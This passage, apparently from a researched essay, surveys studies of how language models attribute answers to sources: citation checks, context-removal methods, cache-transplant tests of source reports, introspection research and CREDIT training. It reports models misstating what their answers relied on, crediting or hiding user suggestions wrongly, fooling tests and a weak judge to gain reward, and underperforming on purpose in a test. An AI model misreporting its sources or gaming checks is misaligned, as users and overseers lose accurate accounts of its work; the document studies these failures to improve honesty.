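Whereas the planting probe tests the citation, Abbas and colleagues test the answer by changing a fact in the documents. To apply their method to the London sentence, a researcher would replace 2003 with 2005 throughout the bus report and ask again. If the model wrote 2005, it followed the report, and if it still wrote 2003, it relied on memory.

The six models tested had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. When they dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model wrote that the empire began in 1037 but still cited two of the passages. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The four models with at least 3 billion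 parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the answers they recalled from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

These rates depend on how the passages were edited. For one model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the smaller change is probably the better test. An early version of the experiment left the true dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates because models could still read the right answer there.

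Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported. First, the two tests measure different failures, since a model could take nearly all its answers from the documents and still choose many of its citations by matching words. Second, the 57% came from a condition meant to provoke post-rationalization, not to estimate how common it is. The third reason, to which they give the most weight, is the correction for titles, because without it their rates were between 12% and 22%.

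Abbas and colleagues also ran four automatic support classifiers on these answers, which did little better than guessing at identifying the answers that came from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the support check passes. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the recalled date and a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch. The experiment mostly shows that these classifiers are bad at noticing a changed number.

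Another approach is to remove text instead of changing it. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random parts of the context many times and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same sentence each time. It then fits a simple formula, which for three pages would look like this:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The score measures how likely the sentence is, and b is the score with no pages. Each w is the weight of a page, and each x is 1 if that page is present and 0 if it is missing. The method favours formulas in which most weights are zero. If the score for the passenger figure is 5 whenever page 3 is present and 1 whenever it is missing, then b is 1, page 3 has a weight of 4, and the other pages have a weight of zero.

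Removing page 9 might barely change the London sentence, because the model can recall the date, but changing the date on page 9 might still change the answer. Removing and editing text can therefore give opposite results for the same sentence. Abbas and colleagues found that this is common. One model could produce the right value without any documents for 220 of the answers, yet in 191 of these cases (87%) it followed the edited passage. If dependence means that the model would not have given the answer without the document, most of those original answers did not depend on it. But the model still followed the document, and would have repeated any plausible error in it.

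This may be why ContextCite did no better than guessing when Abbas and colleagues used it to separate recalled answers from the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it to measure how much each part of the context contributes, which is a different task.

MIRAGE, which Jirui Qi and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's internal calculations instead. It works backwards from the words of an answer to find which parts of the context most influenced them. Abbas and colleagues report that ContextCite needs 32 to 256 forward passes per claim, while MIRAGE needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass runs the model once over the text, and a backward pass traces influence from the output back to the input. The resident's five sentences would therefore need 160 to 1,280 forward passes with ContextCite, or ten forward and five backward passes with MIRAGE.

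The developer of an assistant could run either method when a document is important enough, but users of commercial models usually can't, because those models don't expose the necessary probabilities or internal activity. The resident could try a crude version by deleting page 9, asking again several times, and seeing whether the date still appears.

A method that takes little compute can still be too inaccurate to use. The best measure in Abbas and colleagues' comparison is how much the documents change the model's prediction at the disputed word. Given one recalled answer and one that came from the documents, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. But recalled answers are rare, so at least 55% of the warnings would have been false alarms at every setting they tried. The measure mostly detects whether the model had already learned the fact, rather than whether it relied on that learning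 to answer.

### Whether support is enough

There is a good case that readers need only support for a claim, which would make all this effort unnecessary. The council official wants to know whether London's charge began in 2003. If page 9 confirms the date, it makes no difference where the model learned it. People often cite this way too: a historian who remembers a date from school will look it up in a reference book and cite the book, and nobody considers the footnote dishonest. The cited page may even be more trustworthy than the model's original source, and anyone with the page can check that it supports the claim.

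Wallat and colleagues reply that support can be hard to judge in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and mistakes are serious. They argue that people in these fields need to know that the system really used the document. This is only partly convincing, because a model can rely on a court judgment and still misread it, so a lawyer would have to check the judgment either way.

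Selective citation is a bigger problem. The historian would notice if the reference book gave a different date, but a model that answers first and then looks for matching words could pass over two pages with the date 2002 and cite the one with 2003. Checking only the cited page would not reveal the disagreement. Comparing the sentence with all the retrieved pages would, and this broader test of support doesn't require knowing what the model used.

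Dependence can also change how much a citation is worth as evidence, and a post-rationalized citation sometimes has more evidence behind it than one the model relied on. If the model copied the date from page 9, the official has one source for it. If the model had learned the date elsewhere and page 9 agrees, the official may have two, provided that the report and the training data did not get the date from the same place.

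A citation that supports a sentence is usually enough for checking facts, but not for deciding whose contribution the sentence is. An official who sees page 9 cited would reasonably assume that the London example came from the city's report, when the assistant may have supplied it from training. Knowing what the assistant relied on also matters if a source turns out to be wrong. If the city withdraws its passenger survey, the resident can easily find the sentences that cite it. But the assistant may also have used the survey to choose which arguments to include, and the sentences making those arguments might cite something else or nothing.

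## Whether a model can tell where its answer came from

The resident could simply ask the assistant whether the London date came from the bus report or from its own knowledge. The reply is a source report, and its value depends on what makes the model give one reply and not the other. There are three plausible explanations:

- The model reads the document again. It looks for the date in the bus report and replies "the report" if the date is there.
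- The model judges the answer against what it learned in training. It replies "my own knowledge" if 2003 fits.
- The model draws on a trace of its earlier work. Reading the question and writing the answer left some information about the source inside the model, and the reply depends on that information.

The resident would learn nothing more from the model re-reading the report than from searching it. Having the model judge plausibility would be worse, because the model would label any familiar fact as something it already knew, even one it had just copied. Only a trace could contain information about how the answer was produced.

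### Changing the cache without changing the words

A language model saves computation by storing intermediate results in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new word. At each layer, or stage of calculation, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines the stored values using those weights.

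The numbers cached for a word also depend on the text before it. "What is the capital of France?" leaves different numbers in the cache after a document about Paris than after a document about snow. A researcher can therefore change the cache without changing any word of the question or answer, and see whether the model reports a different source for its answer.

Afendulev and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 155 simple facts such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. They told each model to use any relevant document, even if it contradicted what the model had learned, then gave it a one-sentence document and a question. After the model answered, they asked for the source of its answer, and it had to choose between "context" and "knowledge".

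| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

To test whether the models re-read the document when reporting an answer's source, the researchers deleted the document's entries from the cache after the model had answered, or replaced them with those of another document. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" when the only document left was about Canada. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document naming Paris. None of the four models changed any of its reports, although they could quote the replacement documents when asked.

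The researchers then took two runs that both ended in "Paris", one with the supporting document and one with the snow document. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The second run still had its snow document and the same question and answer, but the model now reported "context". In all four models, and in both directions, every eligible report matched the run the cache entries came from. Copying entries between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. The model's judgement of how plausible the answer was can't explain this result, because the answer was the same before and after the copying. When the researchers used Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the run the entries came from.

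On the two smaller models, the researchers also tried to find the part of the cache that matters. They averaged the stored values in runs with a supporting document, did the same for runs with an irrelevant one, and took the difference, d. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference after the model had answered:

new value = old value ± αd

At three times the natural difference (α = 3), this steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across the four kinds of document, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Directions fitted on some kinds of fact also worked on others. But at the natural difference (α = 1), the steering reversed between none and 43% of reports, depending on the model and the document.

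A test without amplification is more convincing. When the researchers transplanted only the components of the keys and values that lay along the fitted directions, 97.9% of reports changed in one model and 100% in the other. When they transplanted everything except those components, 1.1% and 0% of reports changed.

Steering a model while it was still answering could change its answer. When the two models were given the Tokyo document and told to use it, steering switched them to the remembered answer in 71% and 51% of cases. When they were told to prefer memory, steering in the opposite direction produced the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases. Random changes switched at most about 4% of answers in three of these four tests and 24% in the other. The trace therefore seems related to how the model chooses its source, not only to how it describes the choice afterwards.

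### What the trace might record

These figures do not mean that source reports are 100% accurate, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only "eligible" runs, in which the answer and the source report already matched the table before any editing. This filter suits a test of what causes a report, but it removes the mistakes that a test of accuracy would count. At least 92% of runs passed the filter in nearly every condition, but the questions were easy, the conversations were short and the researchers used only one wording of the source question.

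The trace may also record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. In the table, the model reports "context" whenever the document addresses the question, so a person could predict all four reports from the document and the question alone. For the London date, a reply of "the bus report" might therefore mean only that the report mentions the date.

In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore exists before the model writes its answer. This is consistent with the trace recording what was available, but the model may also settle on a source at that stage. Afendulev and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by keeping the document fixed and changing the instruction about whether to trust it, but the results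 were inconclusive.

### When memory and the document agree

Yu and colleagues use the term attribution blind spot for cases like the London sentence, where memory and the document agree. The signal they propose is the difference in the model's internal activity with and without the document. At each of several layers, they subtract one state from the other and measure how far the result points along a chosen direction, v:

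shift = (state with document − state without document) · v

A simple classifier then uses these shifts to predict whether the document was in the training data. Nearly all the useful information came from inside the model, since removing statistics about the model's output from the classifier only lowered the average score from 0.836 to 0.833.

The signal changed little when the researchers compared passages on similar topics, and it worked on a collection of books, with scores of 0.84 to 0.97. On another collection of Wikipedia passages, it did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where the two groups of passages came from, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. A similar difference may have made their main test too easy. The familiar passages dated from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February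 2018, so the classifier could partly have been detecting newer subject matter. Even a perfect version of this signal would show only that the model had been exposed to the document, not where the London date came from.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* comes closer by creating cases with only one possible source. If a model could recall a name without help, the researchers removed the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. If the model couldn't recall it, they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the passage. A classifier using the model's internal activity identified the source with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 on new cases. Classifiers using only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, which suggests that the wording revealed the source in some cases but not most. When an unrelated passage contained the right answer, the first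 classifier's score fell to about 0.72.

When memory and the passage could both supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. This is plausible because Abbas and colleagues found that a model that could recall an answer usually followed an edited document anyway. But there is no independent record to check the figure against, because the training cases deliberately excluded this situation. If the classifier labeled the London sentence "context", it would be extrapolating from easier cases.

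### Telling its own words from the user's

The resident might ask which words in the letter were their own, rather than asking about facts. In psychology, reality monitoring is a person's ability to tell whether they perceived or imagined what they remember. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. Each model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to decide whether the second word was its own or the user's.

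When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time, but a model that always answered "mine" would get the same score. Their accuracy on the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%. Many of the errors came from models that had miscopied the word.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Some also received feedback after each judgement. The table gives the averages across all six models.

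| After a delay | User's words correct | Model's own words correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.57 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.57 |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute their own words to the user, as people also tend to do in this kind of test. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. Feedback removed the imbalance, but on average it only changed which mistakes the models made, and balanced accuracy stayed barely above guessing.

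Individual models differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two sources fairly well without feedback. In the shorter conversations, feedback improved its judgements further, but the model was then more confident when wrong than when right. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B systematically swapped the two labels, so it did worse than guessing.

Isolated words are harder to attribute than sentences in a letter, and current assistants are much stronger than these models. The researchers also left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the model would have lost the early turns of any conversation that exceeded it. Even so, the resident has little reason to rely on the assistant's memory, because the application can compare the finished letter with the original draft.

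Prefilling means inserting text that a model didn't write into its reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models recognize such text more often than chance, sometimes by relying on style or formatting. The instructions in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), another study of prefilling, tell the model to look for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally choose. A model can follow those instructions by examining the text, as an outside reader could.

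*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) has better evidence that a model's account of its output can draw on its internal state. In one example, researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and Claude said it was an accident. When they also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, much like the source reports in the cache experiments. The second account was false, because the researchers had chosen the word.

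### Whether this is introspection

A model's account of its own work can also have little to do with what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so its account of the addition is also incomplete. A model that reports its sources well could still describe its reasoning badly, because the two replies may rely on different information.

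*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- Changing that state would change the report.
- The influence stays inside the model, so the model isn't just drawing conclusions from text it has already written.
- The model represents the state as a state, and does not merely translate it into words.

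The cache experiments are good evidence that an internal state causes the model's report of its source, even when the question and answer stay the same. They do not test how accurate such reports are in ordinary use, or show whether the model represents its source in the sense of the last criterion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test can easily exaggerate introspection. They re-examined an experiment in which models were given a false statement, such as one placing France's capital in Rome, and had to predict how strongly memory or the statement dominated their internal activity. The models picked the correct level out of three 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only representations of the two names (here, "France" and "Rome") scored 50% to 57%. The classifier had no access to the rest of the prompt or to the model's later processing,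 so the models didn't need either to achieve their scores.

Singh and colleagues also tested models that seemed able to detect when researchers had altered their internal activity. Two of these models gave the same reply when nobody had altered their activity and the prompt had told them to be obsessed with some topic. They may have been detecting that something was unusual, rather than where it came from.

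Part of this dispute matters little for graded disclosure. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number crossed a threshold, and be accurate without monitoring anything in a richer sense. An equally simple mechanism for reporting sources would serve the resident well if it worked, but it might work only in the situations where someone has tested it.

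A model may give a wrong report even when it contains the right information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was six layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. For changes at the first layer, a separate classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the classifier reached 98.3% while the model was still guessing. A developer might therefore learn more about an answer's source by reading the model's internal activity than by asking the model.

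Other researchers are more optimistic about asking the model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways), although success on one task does not easily carry over to another. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Ordinary training may cause some of the failures. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models don't observe their internal states during this training, so they have no chance to learn to report them. Geiping trained several models on questions with measurable answers, such as which of a model's specialized subnetworks had handled a particular word. The models learned to answer many of these questions, but not all. When a tiny rounding difference decided which of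 two subnetworks a model used, the trained model could name both candidates but could only guess which one it had used. Training a model to report its sources is harder, because someone first has to establish which source it used.

A developer may also be able to check a report without knowing the right answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that models trained for long enough on a set of decisions could begin to report their learned preferences accurately, without any training on the reports. Reporting a preference and acting on it used more similar internal computation in the models that reported accurately than in those that didn't. If this holds beyond their restricted setting, a developer could test whether a source report draws on the process that produced the answer.

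### When to rely on a source report

The cache experiments suggest that the resident should ask about sources immediately, in the same conversation. Afendulev and colleagues could replace a document while keeping the cache for the question and answer, but an ordinary application would have to recompute the cache for everything after the new document. If the resident swapped in a corrected bus report and then asked where the London date came from, the model would reprocess its old answer with the new document in context. The transplant results suggest that its reply would reflect the new document, even though the model wrote the answer before the swap. Switching to another model before asking would have a similar effect, because the new model would have only the words of the conversation and no trace of how the first model produced them.

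A reply of "the bus report" gives the resident a page to check. It doesn't show that the model needed the page, so an application that displays the reply should label it as the model's own account, not as a record. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests how often leading models get such attributions right. It removes the information and checks whether the answer changes.

The reply "my own knowledge" needs even more care. Afendulev and colleagues used only facts that the models could recall correctly, so "context" and "knowledge" covered every case. If the assistant invented the forty-hour figure, neither label fits. If it had to choose one, it might well reply "knowledge", and the resident could mistake the invented number for something the assistant had learned.

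## Training models to say what an answer depended on

Self-attribution is a model's own statement of which supplied information its answer depended on. If a model hasn't been trained in self-attribution, its source report may show only that a document was available. It would be more useful to tell the resident whether the assistant would have given the same answer without the bus report. *Did the Model Use That?*, by Zikai Zhou and colleagues, describes CREDIT, a method for training models to self-attribute accurately.

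A model's statement of what its answer depended on matters most when the model agrees with the user. Suppose a user writes that London's congestion charge probably began in 2003, and the model confirms it. The reply is evidence for the date only if the model would have answered 2003 without the user's suggestion.

### Influence as a changed answer

To determine whether a suggestion influenced a model's answer, Zhou and colleagues have the model answer a question once with the suggestion, then four times without it because its answers can vary. They classify the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and at most one of the four other answers matches it. They classify it as non-influential if three or four match, or if the model did not adopt it. If exactly two match, they leave the case unscored.

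The table applies this rule to the resident's suggestion of 2003.

| Answer with the suggestion | Four answers without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2002, 2005, 2003, 2002 | Influential (one match) |
| 2003 | 2003, 2003, 2002, 2003 | Non-influential (three matches) |
| 2003 | 2003, 2002, 2003, 2005 | Unscored (two matches) |
| 2005 | 2005, 2002, 2005, 2005 | Non-influential (not adopted) |

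Only about 1% to 6% of suggestions fell into the unscored middle range, and a stricter rule requiring zero or four matches barely changed the results.

Under the rule, a suggestion is influential if it changed the answer, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A "non-influential" suggestion may still have reinforced an answer the model already favoured, or prompted the model to correct the suggestion, as may have happened in the last row.

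### What current models disclose

The researchers tested how well eleven existing frontier models do this by asking them 1,708 questions, each once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. They told the models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it leaves uncredited. A model that always or never credits the user scores 0.50.

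All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, often credited suggestions that had made no difference.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
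| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Suggestions influenced 282 of GPT-5 mini's answers, and it credited the suggestion in 71% of them, or about 200. It also credited suggestions about 2,000 times when they had not influenced the answer. A user who saw a suggestion named in its "RELIED ON" line would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the suggestion had influenced the answer.

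Frontier models changed roughly 4% to 12% of their answers to match a suggestion, depending on the model. Most of the "none" lines were therefore accurate, but a user can't tell which ones.

The models disclosed the influence elsewhere in their replies in only 0% to 3% of the cases checked. A fairer objection is that the instruction never spelled out the removal test, and "depends on" can mean other things. Spelling out the test raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 0.04 to 0.07 and did not improve the scores of two other small open models. The wording could still explain part of the frontier models' low scores.

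A model's honesty about using one kind of information also does little to predict its honesty about using another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 92% of influential answer keys when they were in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation), but only 8% of influential suggestions from users.

### Correcting the last line

CREDIT turns the removal test into training data in four steps:

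1. **Generate.** The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. It ends each response with its own "RELIED ON" line.
2. **Measure.** The model answers each question four times without the extra information, and the researchers' software labels the information as influential or not. It drops the unscored cases.
3. **Relabel.** The software replaces only the last line. For an influential suggestion, the new line names the suggestion and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". For a non-influential one, it reads "none".
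4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers train the model further on its own corrected responses. They use at most two non-influential examples for each influential one, so that "none" does not swamp the rest.

Each model needs its own labels, because a suggestion that changes one model's answer may only repeat the answer another model would have given anyway. People don't have to do the labeling. All four trained models improved on a test set of 105 trivia questions.

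| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

On the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. The best frontier model scored 0.66, but none of the frontier models had been trained for the task. CREDIT did not make Qwen3-8B harder to mislead. When given a wrong suggestion, it answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% afterwards.

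The training depends on correct labels. When the researchers shuffled the new last lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B learned the format but scored 0.50. It also matters where the model acknowledges the suggestion. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method, adds a sentence to that reasoning admitting that the suggestion is shaping the answer. A model trained this way scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its final answer. The training examples had kept the model's old last lines, many of which wrongly read "none", so the researchers repeated the training without using those lines. The final answers still credited none of 52 influential suggestions.

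Part of CREDIT's score is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89 without consulting a model. The rule works because a model's answer rarely matches a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it. The useful test is the resident's situation, where the answer and the suggestion agree. There the rule does no better than chance, while the three main CREDIT models scored between 0.69 and 0.82.

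Even those scores don't require the model to inspect its own workings. A simple classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well (AUROC 0.78), presumably because some questions are harder. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement contains extra information, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects.

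### Remaining errors and transfer

Across user suggestions and five other types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong about what its answer depended on in 339 of 2,121 scored responses, or about one in six. Annotators examined 100 of these errors, including 50 in which the model wrongly credited the information for its answer. In 48 of those 50, it would have given the same answer anyway. For example, the model answered 32 in all four attempts when asked without help how many houses a Monopoly set contains. When a user suggested 32, it stated that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion.

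In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, without a suggestion, it correctly named Patrick Duffy's character in *Dallas* as Bobby Ewing all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it adopted the wrong name and wrote "RELIED ON: none".

Sometimes the model gave the correct attribution in its reasoning but not in its final line. One question came with a tag that gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer, and the model's reasoning ended by crediting the tag, but its final line read "none". Among responses with a draft attribution in the reasoning, the final line contradicted the draft in 2% before training and 26% afterwards. The increase was a side effect of correcting only the final line during training.

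Training a model to report its use of one type of information can make it worse at reporting others. Qwen3-8B's score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training on user suggestions alone, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on all four types raised the tool-output score to 0.84 and also helped with some types that were not in the training data. Scores rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags attached to a question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts, but these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the researchers reworded the material. Scores for notes in the system prompt hardly improved.

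The test most similar to the bus report used science questions with long passages arguing for a wrong answer. Before CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it had influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it had not. Three CREDIT training runs cut the rate of false credit to between 21% and 38%, while the model still credited 86% to 92% of the influential passages. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and every model trained with CREDIT had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

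A developer could skip the training and rerun the model without the information each time. Labels based on one extra answer match those based on four with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. But every source needs its own reruns, and some information, such as the earlier conversation, is hard to remove without changing the task. CREDIT needs reruns only during training, but it is somewhat less accurate.

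### Rewards for honesty, explanation and citation

Other training methods reward a model for being honest about its work, but they define honesty differently. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one such method, called confessions, in 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions, and a judging model rewards this report only for honesty. Confessing to bad behaviour does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

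Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. It is usually easy for the model to point out its own trick and for the judge to check the claim.

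In one experiment, a model learned to fool a weak judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the original confessions work missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Confessions look less suited to reporting what influenced an answer. When the task was to detect whether a hint had affected an answer, a monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues find this unsurprising, since confessions are meant to report wrongdoing. They also report that models confess less reliably when they fail because they are confused, and a model that doesn't notice a suggestion's effect is arguably in that position. In a test of deliberate underperformance, many apparent failures came from models that admitted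 giving wrong answers but did not state why, which self-attribution would require.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a reward much closer to CREDIT's labels. They insert a word or a hint into a question and see whether the model's decision changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might decide that Jordan wants the credit. The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions the inserted word and the word changed the decision, or if neither is true. Otherwise it earns 0.

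This training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 in two 8-billion-parameter models. If half the cases are influential and the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.83, which is close to CREDIT's results, though the tasks differ. Models trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had mattered became good at answering that question, but their explanations still often denied the influence.

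Transfer was weak here too. Training on random words helped one model slightly with users' hints (a correlation of 0.18), but training on hints did not help with random words. Cheah and colleagues measured influence only once, before training, so some labels may have become outdated as the model changed. Part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels.

Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward and got only 0.51. They had not balanced the examples, and about 79% of the model's attempts were non-influential, so the model could earn most of the reward by never crediting anyone. Their version also left out other parts of the original method, and they draw no conclusion about it.

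Citation training can reward dependence as well. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by how the cited text affects the probability of the sentence the model wrote:

reward = log p(sentence | cited text only) − log p(sentence | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the passenger figure has a probability of 0.6 given only page 3 of the bus report, and 0.005 given everything except that page. The reward for citing page 3 is log(0.6/0.005), or about 4.8. If the London sentence has a probability of 0.5 given only page 9 and 0.45 without it, the reward for citing page 9 is only about 0.1, because the page barely changes the sentence's probability.

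The researchers sampled ten possible citations for each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it. The preferred citations were slightly longer, so they had to keep the model from learning to cite more text instead of better text. Training, followed by another round of choosing among ten possible citations, raised the model's citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100.

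That score measures support, as judged by GPT-4o, so the gain does not show that the answer depended more on the cited sentences. Abbas and colleagues tested how well each half of the reward distinguishes recalled answers from ones that came from the documents. Averaged over six models, the drop in probability when the cited text was removed scored 0.59, and the probability with only that text scored 0.67, where guessing would score 0.50.

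Other citation rewards aren't designed to measure dependence. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judging model rates how well the cited passage supports each of a research agent's claims. An agent that recalled the London date and then found page 9 would get full marks for the citation, while CREDIT would train it to write "none".

### Hard cases for the definition

Removing one source at a time gives a misleading result when either of two sources would be enough. Suppose the assistant does not know the London date, and both the bus report and a search result give it. If one is removed, the assistant can still read the date in the other. Neither source is influential by CREDIT's definition, so the correct line is "none", although the assistant would have had no answer without at least one of them.

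In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), 30 of 145 annotated questions about long documents were about a fact that appeared in more than one place. A procedure that masks each part of a page and discards ambiguous results kept only 37% of these questions, compared with 68% of the others. Test sets made this way would therefore contain too few questions about repeated facts, which are the hard cases.

Researchers disagree about how to divide the credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents, where removing one of two identical agents changes nothing. It compares removal with the Shapley value, which adds the contributors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Under the Shapley value, the two London sources each get half the credit, because whichever comes first supplies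 the date and the other adds nothing. By contrast, a method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) deliberately credits a passage only for what the rest of the context cannot supply.

For the resident, "either source would have been enough" is clearer than giving each source half the credit. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, use such labels to test ten models that read both text and images. They asked each model what it would have answered from the text or the image alone, then removed one and checked its answer. For graph problems presented in both forms, the models' accounts implied that either form was enough in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in only 54.6%. For film genres, the accounts implied that the model needed both the plot summary and the poster in 14.3% of cases, but it actually needed both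 in 38%.

Training could use the same labels, but the number of answers needed to test every combination of sources grows quickly as sources are added. With three sources, there are seven ways to leave out at least one, so generating four answers for each would take 28. Ten sources would take 4,092.

CREDIT's definition also assumes that each source points to a complete answer. If the assistant calculated the 40 hours from a time saving in the bus report and a number of trips in the resident's draft, neither source would contain the figure, and both would count as non-influential. Checking whether the answer changes when a source is removed would fix this case.

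A test that compares answers would miss information that changes only the style. For example, the resident's draft might make the assistant's letter more formal without changing any facts. A model's wording varies each time it answers anyway, so to detect the draft's influence, a developer would have to check whether letters written with the draft differ more from letters written without it than letters written without it differ from one another.

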